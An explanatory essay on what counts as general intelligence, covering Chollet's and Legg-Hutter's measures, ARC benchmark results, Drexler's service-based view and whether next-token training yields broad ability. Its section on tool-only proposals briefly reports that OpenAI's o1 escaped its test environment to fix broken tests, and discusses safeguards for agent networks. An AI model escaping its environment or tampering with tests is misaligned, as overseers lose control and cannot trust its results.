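Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it started with, how much practice it had and how far the test differed from the practice. In slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here ω is the value we place on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other three symbols are amounts of information, each divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that program already present in the system at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives in training. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of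 that program that would still be missing given only the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Suppose the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all learn to solve it.

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A slow learner that needs much of the material again and again | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
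| A program into which an engineer wrote 900 of the 1,000 bits | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

All three are equally skilled, but the quick learner scores at least six times as high as the hand-written program. If the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test, the generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet concludes that intelligence is not curve-fitting, so the removal firm's regression line does not count as intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

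Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formula that ignores how a system came by its skill. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. An environment, μ, is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but a good learner would change its guess if it noticed that the coins were biased. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate,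 though for chance events it only has to compute the probabilities. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification but welcomes the emphasis on a wide range of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*,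 acknowledge that the formula is hard to turn into a test because a computer can only approach the true value in the limit.

The two formulas differ on whether narrow skills can add up to general intelligence. The weights in Legg and Hutter's sum shrink so fast that a finite list of simple environments accounts for almost all of the total. An enormous program with a ready-made strategy for each of them could therefore score close to the maximum, provided it could tell which environment it was in. The same program would score close to zero by Chollet's formula, because its makers had put the solutions in beforehand. So part of the disagreement is about what to call intelligence. Chollet's definition seems better for predicting how a system will cope with work its makers did not foresee.

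### First steps and AI-complete problems

People often describe success at one task as a first step towards general AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collected examples of such claims about Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, among others. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that these claims wrongly assume a continuum from narrow to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

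Dreyfus and Mitchell see common sense as the unexpected obstacle to general intelligence. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs made of rules that human experts had written down. The programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts also relied on knowledge they had never thought to state. These failures are good evidence that success in one area often doesn't lead to general intelligence, but they don't show that it never does. The monkey analogy only helps if we already know that a program's approach can't lead there. GPT-3 fits poorly on Mitchell's list, since its successors can attempt far more kinds of task than it could.

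A related idea is that some problems are AI-complete, meaning that a machine could solve them only if it had general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Translation was a standard candidate. To translate "the cup hit the floor and it broke" into German, a translator has to choose between two words for "it", which requires knowing that cups break more easily than floors. If a whole job were AI-complete, no set of narrow tools could do it.

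Such predictions have a poor record. Mitchell herself counts translation among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines, and programs that only translated were already useful before language models took over much of the work. Perfect translation may still need general intelligence, but customers seldom need perfect translation. Nobody has proved that any everyday task is AI-complete, so calling a task AI-complete is a guess about how hard it is.

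### What an ARC puzzle asks

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A puzzle starts with about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new grid and has to construct the matching second grid from scratch, including its height and width. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong, though the original rules allow three attempts.

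The puzzles use no words or symbols. They rely only on knowledge that Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after: the basics of number and geometry, and the facts that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. He meant this to stop anyone from using data or hand-written rules to get a high score. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without practice.

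### How AI systems did on the three versions

The first version remained unsolved for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and published the paper. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that language models that answer without this reasoning were still doing poorly in March 2026.

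ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. Commercial systems did better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and that a Poetiq system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle.

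The foundation believes that part of this progress came from training on ARC-style puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate new puzzles in that style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, few private puzzles are really new to it. The foundation cites as evidence a Gemini model that used ARC's numbering of the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not that it had trained on millions of puzzles. The foundation also accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to handle new problems.

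ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was meant to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid, without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete at least six levels. Scores depend on the number of moves, so trying everything at random lowers the score. People solved every game in testing, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

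Part of the difficulty lay in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and compressing the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores for Astra, a newer OpenAI model:

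| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large gain. It is debatable which harness is fairer for comparing a machine with people. A person doesn't lose their train of thought after each move, which favours the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

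The foundation had also wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the median human player on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves, though the median covers only the players who finished the level. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It is now looking for tests of open-ended innovation.

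This result counts against the view that training on data could never produce quick learning in an unfamiliar setting. It doesn't refute Chollet's definition, because counting moves measures only the experience gained during the game. His formula also divides by what the system had at the start, and the score doesn't measure how much of Astra's training resembled these games. But someone who accepts his definition could use this defence against any result, so it needs a way to measure that earlier training, or at least a new test that the same model fails.

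### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder reported that he called it "complete BS". He holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. If he is right, narrow skill can't differ in kind from general intelligence, because all intelligence is more or less narrow.

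Supporters of this position often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. The searcher finds a coin in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one, while the last arrangement has no coins. These figures are the same whatever order the searcher chooses. Starting with the left-hand box is better if people usually leave coins there, but worse if they usually leave them in the right-hand box.

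The theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely, as with the eight arrangements. In our world, however, the laws of physics make some patterns far more common than others. Chollet therefore argues that the theorems show a learner must make assumptions about its world, but do not rule out broad ability within ours. He agrees that people are specialised, and so calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

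Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. He wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a brain, like the idealised computer known as a Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

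LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, since people's actual limits let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, in their view, is good at chess only by human standards. They are right that Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet, because any home computer with unlimited memory would also meet it. But nothing could meet their own criterion, and it removes a useful distinction between a person who can learn most office jobs and a program that can only transcribe.

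The two camps are closer than the exchange suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure AI by how fast it learns new tasks, and they say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general. In January 2026, eight months before Astra's results, Hassabis and LeCun both doubted that language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. In practice, the camps disagree about what to build. LeCun and his colleagues expect a system that only folds proteins to do so better than one that also folds laundry, so for demanding work they would build the best specialists available and, where necessary, engineer them to work together.

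## The view that connected narrow tools can do what a general intelligence does

On this view, a group of specialists might be general even if every member is narrow. Similarly, a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied the idea to the mind. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposes that a mind consists of many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares each one to a typical component of a computer program. In one of Minsky's examples, a child stacks blocks using several agents, none of which could build a tower alone. An agent called Builder calls on others to choose a spot, add a block and decide when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds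 a block relies on further agents to find one, pick it up and put it on top.

If Minsky is right, a general intelligence can be made of parts that are not generally intelligent themselves. But he claimed only that agents produce intelligence when they are joined "in certain very special ways", and he suspected that much of the mind's power came from the messy connections between them. A firm that buys a regression program and a transcription program has some parts, but it still lacks the connections between them.

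### Drexler's service that builds services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, turned the idea into a forecast about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services. A service is a task that a system does for a client, who may be a person or another program. Many researchers who worried about advanced AI had instead expected a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself.

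No single service needs every ability. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to design aircraft. But general intelligence includes doing new tasks, and a fixed list of services will always lack something. Suppose a farmer wants a program that recognises a plant disease, and none of the 1,000 services in a collection covers it. If the collection also has a service that builds services, that service can gather photographs, train a program on them, test it and add it to the collection. Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to supply new services. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

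The plant program may never learn anything after its release. Drexler thinks people confuse learning with competence because the two go together in humans. But even a human expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. In Chollet's terms, the plant program has skill, and the service that built it has the ability to acquire skill. Both agree that a collection of skills is not general intelligence, but Drexler doesn't think the system that uses the skills has to be the one that can acquire them.

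It is harder to say whether the service that builds other services is narrow. Drexler divides its work among smaller services that interpret the client's request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, write and test the program, and monitor it in use. Each of these can rely on still narrower services. He pictures all services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. If a service covers the requested task, the request goes to that service. If none does, it goes to a system that can train a new service on demand, or, when the gap is too wide for that, to a broader and more expensive system that does AI research.

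The builder as a whole is not narrow, because its input can be any request. "Build whatever the client needs" covers many different tasks. The builder's parts might all be narrow, but nobody has shown this. Interpreting a request, for example, can require knowledge of whatever the request involves. Drexler, too, describes an integrated collection of tools that can extend itself as general artificial intelligence, and denies only that it has to be one agent.

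His main evidence is that large organisations already work this way. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who trained separately and need little of each other's knowledge. He also cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them topics. Both examples support his view less than they seem to. Researchers trained the small networks together as one system, so nobody had to connect finished products. A company's employees are all generally intelligent, so an accountant who can't make sense of an invoice can ask the chemist about it.

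### A patchwork of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider agents rather than single-purpose services. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has that ability alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. One agent delegates finding news and company filings to a second, extracting figures such as revenue to a third, and analysing trends by running code to a fourth, then writes the summary.

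They expect such groups to form because the best general models cost too much for most tasks. Businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and need software that sends each task to the right one. A better coordinating program could suddenly make the group far more capable, even with the same members. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) derives a similar result from a mathematical model of groups of agents. In the model, an operator can change how the group behaves by improving only its routing and communication, and tests of single agents would not detect the change.

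Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network that hires people for specialised or physical tasks would also count as general, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives. This is a hypothesis about the future, and it concerns agents much more capable than a tool like k-means. Agents that search, read documents and write code usually run on language models, which are already fairly broad. If a network of them became general, that would not show that a network of much simpler tools could.

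### A market research report made with four tools

Suppose a coffee roaster asks a market research analyst whether a monthly subscription would sell at 15 euros. The analyst interviews 40 customers, and a transcription program turns the recordings into text. The k-means clustering algorithm needs numbers, so the analyst reads the transcripts and enters how many cups of coffee each person drinks per week and how many bags they buy as gifts per year. The analyst sets k-means to find two groups, and it separates regular drinkers from people who mostly buy coffee as gifts.

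The roaster has already tried four prices on regular drinkers, each in a different town of about the same size:

| Monthly price in euros | Subscriptions sold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 |
| 12 | 80 |
| 14 | 60 |
| 16 | 50 |

Linear regression gives subscriptions = 161 − 7 × price. Each extra euro means seven fewer subscriptions per town, and the forecast at 15 euros is 56. The analyst then writes the report with an autocompletion program.

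The analyst, not the tools, chose the question. If the roaster's real problem is that existing customers are leaving, a forecast of new subscriptions won't help much. The analyst also set k. With k = 3, the regular drinkers might have split into people who drink at home and people who buy for an office, and the offices might pay more.

A biased sample is harder to catch. If all 40 people came from the roaster's mailing list, they already like its coffee, and the sample leaves out people who have never tried it. This bias doesn't raise the word error rate, make the groups less compact, or worsen any other tool's result on its own objective.

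Then the client calls to say that a competitor has just cut its prices, and she wants to know by Friday how this affects the forecast. The regression has no input for a competitor's price, and none of the four tools can look that price up. She also asks why she should believe the figure of 56, and the autocompletion program can only suggest likely words for an answer, whether or not they are true.

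One answer is to add more tools, such as a program that compares the interviewees' ages with those of the whole town and another that chooses k by a rule. This works for gaps that somebody has foreseen, but the rest require something like Drexler's service that builds services. The example therefore counts against the idea that connecting a fixed set of tools, even a large one, makes them general, but not against Drexler, who never claimed this.

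A fixed set of tools could still do the whole job if the roaster always wanted the same forecast from the same kind of data and never telephoned.

### Fixed chains and chains run by a general model

Developers can match tasks to services in advance or, as Drexler notes, leave the matching until the system is running. In a fixed chain, a programmer codes the order of the steps. Each recording goes to the transcription program, the numbers go to k-means with k = 2, and the forecast goes into a template. If an interview is in Portuguese and the transcription program handles only English, the chain stops or passes nonsense to the next tool, unless the programmer wrote a rule for that case.

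In the other arrangement, a language model receives the client's request and a list of tools. It picks a tool, processes the output and chooses the next step. If a transcript made no sense, the model could identify the language and rerun the step with another transcription program. If asked about the competitor, it could search for the new prices and set up a different regression.

A good report from this second arrangement would be weak evidence that narrow tools are enough, because a general model did the work the tools could not. The model may hardly need the tools, since a language model that can write code can write k-means in a few lines. A fairer test would run the same tools on the same requests with fixed code in place of the model. If only the chain run by the model could handle the requests, the general part was necessary. Burnell and colleagues would assess the model and its tools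 as one system, which may well be general, but the model in it was already general.

Many chains follow a plan they can't change but include one broad component. For instance, a programmer can fix the order of the steps and use a language model to turn the transcripts into numbers. The success of such a chain wouldn't show that narrow components are enough.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update to the report, Drexler revises his view to account for language models. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He had argued that packing broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated, and he concedes that language models weaken this argument significantly, though not decisively. He points out that developers still adapt general models to particular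 tasks because the specialised versions perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from 2023, likewise finds that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many uses. In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that AI could have become modular, but the field had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. The reply was that human assistants are general too, and people still divide their work into separate roles. These points can both be true, since a law firm might give ten agents different roles and run them all on one model. Dividing the work this way doesn't show that a narrow tool could fill any of those roles.

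### Competition from unified systems and agents

Even if a collection of services could be general, people might not build one if a single system did the work better. Richard Ngo, who discussed Drexler's model with him several times, argues this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He is broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. But he expects the first strongly superhuman AGI to be a unified agent.

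One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the comments. He accepts that an AGI might consist of modules, but he thinks modules whose roles and connections are learned in training will outperform those that people specify. Speech recognition fits his argument, since one trained network replaced the three parts that engineers had connected by hand.

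Ngo also observes that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build one system that has them, especially if it can learn new tasks without retraining. The success of language models supports this argument. Drexler's report has a better answer on dividing tasks, which is that organic chemistry and financial management share so little that a single system would have to reproduce the division internally, where nobody can easily inspect it.

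Ngo still objects that whatever combines the modules for new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world. The service that builds services raises the same difficulty. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the combining system into smaller services too, and concludes that their real disagreement is about whether a system divided that way could compete.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outcompete tools. Gwern uses "tool" to mean a system that gives information to a person, who then decides what to do. Such a tool need not be narrow, since a chatbot that only answers questions can be fairly general.

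Gwern argues on economic grounds that the person using the tools becomes the bottleneck. If tools take four hours of an eight-hour job and an analyst takes the other four, even infinitely fast tools would only halve the time. The better the tools get, the more an employer gains by replacing the analyst. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, the human players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

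Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to examine. An experiment that stops once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data of a fixed-size one. An agent can also always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Language models pose a problem for the argument about learning because, as Drexler notes in the update, they acquired extensive knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action. Drexler responds to the economic argument that speed matters less in strategic decisions than in fast-moving markets or battles, so people can take the time to choose among options that an AI proposes. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Still, the economic argument seems right for ordinary office work. The person who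 connects the four tools is the slowest part of the chain, and a firm that wants to speed it up will be tempted to let a general model connect them.

Connecting the tools also takes work. Twenty tools have 380 possible one-way connections, and without a common standard, a programmer may have to write a converter for each connection the firm uses. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol reduce this work because each tool needs only one connector. Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to stay sparse if connecting them continues to take a lot of work, and to grow very quickly if it comes to take almost none.

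But a protocol doesn't guarantee that data means the same thing in both tools. If the regression predicts 56 subscriptions per town and the report gives 56 for the whole country, the report is wrong even though the data is in the correct format. Interfaces also discard information. If a customer says "Oh, I'd love to pay fifteen euros" sarcastically, the customer looks like an enthusiastic buyer in the transcript, and no later tool can recover the tone. A single model that takes the recording as input could use the tone. Each added step is also another chance for error, so the whole chain is less likely to succeed.

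### Proposals to build only tools

Some people who fear losing control of advanced AI want developers to build only narrow systems. Under such a rule, society would give up very little if connected narrow tools could do nearly everything that a general system could. Otherwise, it would give up everything that needs generality, and any company or country that broke the rule would gain a large advantage.

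Other proposals would allow general systems but not agents. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of a "tool-AGI" in 2011. Karnofsky modeled it on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. The tool in this proposal is already general, so narrow tools don't have to be combined, but the proposal depends on people to keep making the decisions even when an agent would be faster.

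Some writers doubt that would last. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but says researchers will probably build agents anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

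Drexler also recommends that developers keep to bounded services, since they can test components separately and use some to check others. He expects them to lose little by this, because the services would supply everything useful that a general agent could. He also admits that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

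If connected narrow tools can do what a general intelligence does, a rule allowing only narrow tools would sacrifice little capability but be hard to enforce. A regulator could test and approve every tool separately and still let a general system through. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards for the network as well as for each agent, including audited markets where agents trade services, partly or wholly cut off from the outside world. A regulator would also have to decide whether to allow the service that builds new services. Allowing it would make the collection general by Drexler's definition, even if every tool it builds is narrow, while banning it would mean the collection could grow only as fast as people can build tools themselves.

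## The view that training on one narrow task can produce general ability

The broadest AI systems grew out of autocompletion, which sounds like the narrowest of the four tools. If training on one task can produce many abilities, a developer doesn't have to connect specialized tools or build a service that creates them. Whether a model with many abilities is generally intelligent is a separate question.

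### What it takes to predict the next token

A large language model starts its training on the same task as the program that counted words in four messages. It gets some text and has to predict what comes next. The objective is

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

where T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model gave to that token after seeing the ones before it. L is an average penalty, measured in bits, and training makes it as small as possible. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gave 1/64, the penalty is 6 bits.

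Suppose the training text contains these three lines, and the model has to predict the last word or number of each:

- The capital of Portugal is Lisbon
- 17 + 26 = 43
- maison → house, chat → cat, chien → dog

Grammar alone narrows the first ending to the name of a place. A model that spread its probability evenly over 64 cities would have a loss of 6 bits on "Lisbon", while one that had stored the fact would have a loss of almost zero.

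For the second line, a model could memorise sums, but there are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers and 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers. A model that has learned to carry digits can handle all of them.

The third line comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). It requires some French, and the model also has to infer from two examples that the task is translation into English. Learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

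Next-token prediction is therefore narrow only in its format, because the input is always text and the output is always a token. A large collection of text contains a wide variety of problems, and a model can lower L by getting better at any of them. Training to lower L may not produce these abilities, though, because a model can also lower it by memorising or by using shortcuts that fail in unusual cases.

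### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token of web pages. It had not been trained to summarise, but when researchers added "TL;DR:" (an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary) to the end of an article, it wrote a summary, though not a good one. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and could do many tasks when given a few examples in its input.

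In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit sums right, about 80% of three-digit sums, and only about a tenth of five-digit sums. A complete rule for carrying digits would work as well for five digits as for two, so GPT-3 had learned something more limited.

Developers have since added a second kind of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is now to maximize the average score of the model's own answers. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 4,817 + 2,596. Three forget to carry a digit and end in 7,313, and one ends in the correct 7,413. Only the correct attempt gets a high score, so training makes its steps more likely. Next-token training on a web page with the same four attempts would have made the mistake more likely, because it appears more often.

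OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, one of its 2026 models, by reinforcement learning to reason before it responds, and its main competitors use similar methods. Such a model does output one token at a time, but calling it autocomplete ignores what its later training rewarded. That later training also weakens the view that a single task was enough to produce general ability. GPT-3's breadth did come from next-token prediction, but a 2026 model has also practised many tasks its developers chose, and it's hard to tell how much each kind of training contributed.

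### Why a transcription model stays narrow

Whisper's decoder also predicts the next token, so the form of the objective alone can't explain why language models are broad. Whisper is probably narrower because it has the recording as well as the earlier text. The recording supplies nearly everything that a language model would have to learn about the world to predict the same words. If the speaker says that the capital of Portugal is Lisbon, a transcription model can get "Lisbon" from the sound without knowing any geography. If the speaker says that 17 plus 26 is 44, the correct transcript is 44, so a model that corrected the sum to 43 would be penalised.

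Whisper and models trained on web pages also differ in the variety of their training examples. Nearly all of Whisper's examples pair speech with a transcript or an English translation, and transcribing and translating into English are what it can do. Web pages contain recipes, proofs, quarrels and computer programs. The European Commission's two example models, which used equal amounts of computation, also differ in how varied their training examples are.

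### Learning linear regression from examples in the input

Language models train on so much text that it is hard to know whether they learn a new task from the examples in the input or recognise one they saw in training. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on numbers alone. The network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models, and had 9.5 million parameters.

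For the removal firm, the network's input would be "1 room, 2 hours, 2 rooms, 3 hours, 3 rooms, 5 hours, 4 rooms", and it would have to predict the hours for 4 rooms. In the experiment, each example had 20 inputs instead of one, and the outputs followed a linear rule exactly. The researchers drew 20 new slopes at random for every training sequence, so the network could not reuse one set and had to learn to find the slopes, or do something equivalent, from the examples in each sequence. Training minimized the squared error of its predictions. The network saw 32 million different sets of slopes during training.

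The researchers then tested the network on new sets, with its parameters fixed, and compared it with least squares. On their scale, a program that always answers zero has an error of 1. Twenty examples are enough to determine 20 slopes, so least squares had no error from that point on. The network had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorization can't explain this result. If the network had picked the best match from the 32 million sets of slopes it had seen, its error would have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 sets. The best match from those would give an error of about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well as the original.

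It was less reliable on inputs of a different size from those in training:

| Change made after training | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Slopes tripled | 0.0278 |
| Inputs halved | 0.013 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs cut to a third | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

Least squares has an error of zero in every row. Switching from metres to feet roughly triples the inputs, which makes no difference to least squares but ruins the network's predictions. The network also stopped improving after about ten examples when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. It handled other changes well, such as random noise in the outputs, so it had learned a procedure that works like least squares near its training data but fails further away.

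### General models and dedicated tools

Garg and colleagues trained other networks on harder problems, including decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples, the network trained on decision trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, since nothing else about the inputs affected the answer. The comparison still favours the network, because it had trained on a vast number of trees of exactly this kind and so, in Chollet's terms, started with far more prior knowledge of the task.

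Researchers have since applied this method to real tables. TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables, takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing column. In its developers' tests, published in Nature in 2025, it beat carefully tuned tree programs on tables of up to 10,000 rows. These results are good evidence that one network can replace many separately fitted models, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots, because TabPFN is also a specialist and can't write a letter or answer the telephone. For language models, Garg and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, by Pesut and by Dinh and colleagues, which found that GPT-3 could learn from small tables with more than trivial accuracy.

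A general model that can do a narrow tool's work may need far more computation to do it. A network needs roughly two operations per parameter for each item it reads, so even this small transformer would need about 19 million operations per item. The removal firm's formula takes a few dozen operations in total, and anyone can check the answer. A language model that can write code would do better to write the least squares formula and run it. The firm would then need the general model only to recognise that a straight line suits the problem, and the narrow tool would still calculate the answer.

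### A profile of ten abilities

A model that can translate, write code and fit a line is broad, but it may not be broad enough to count as generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and an AGI would score 100%.

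| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

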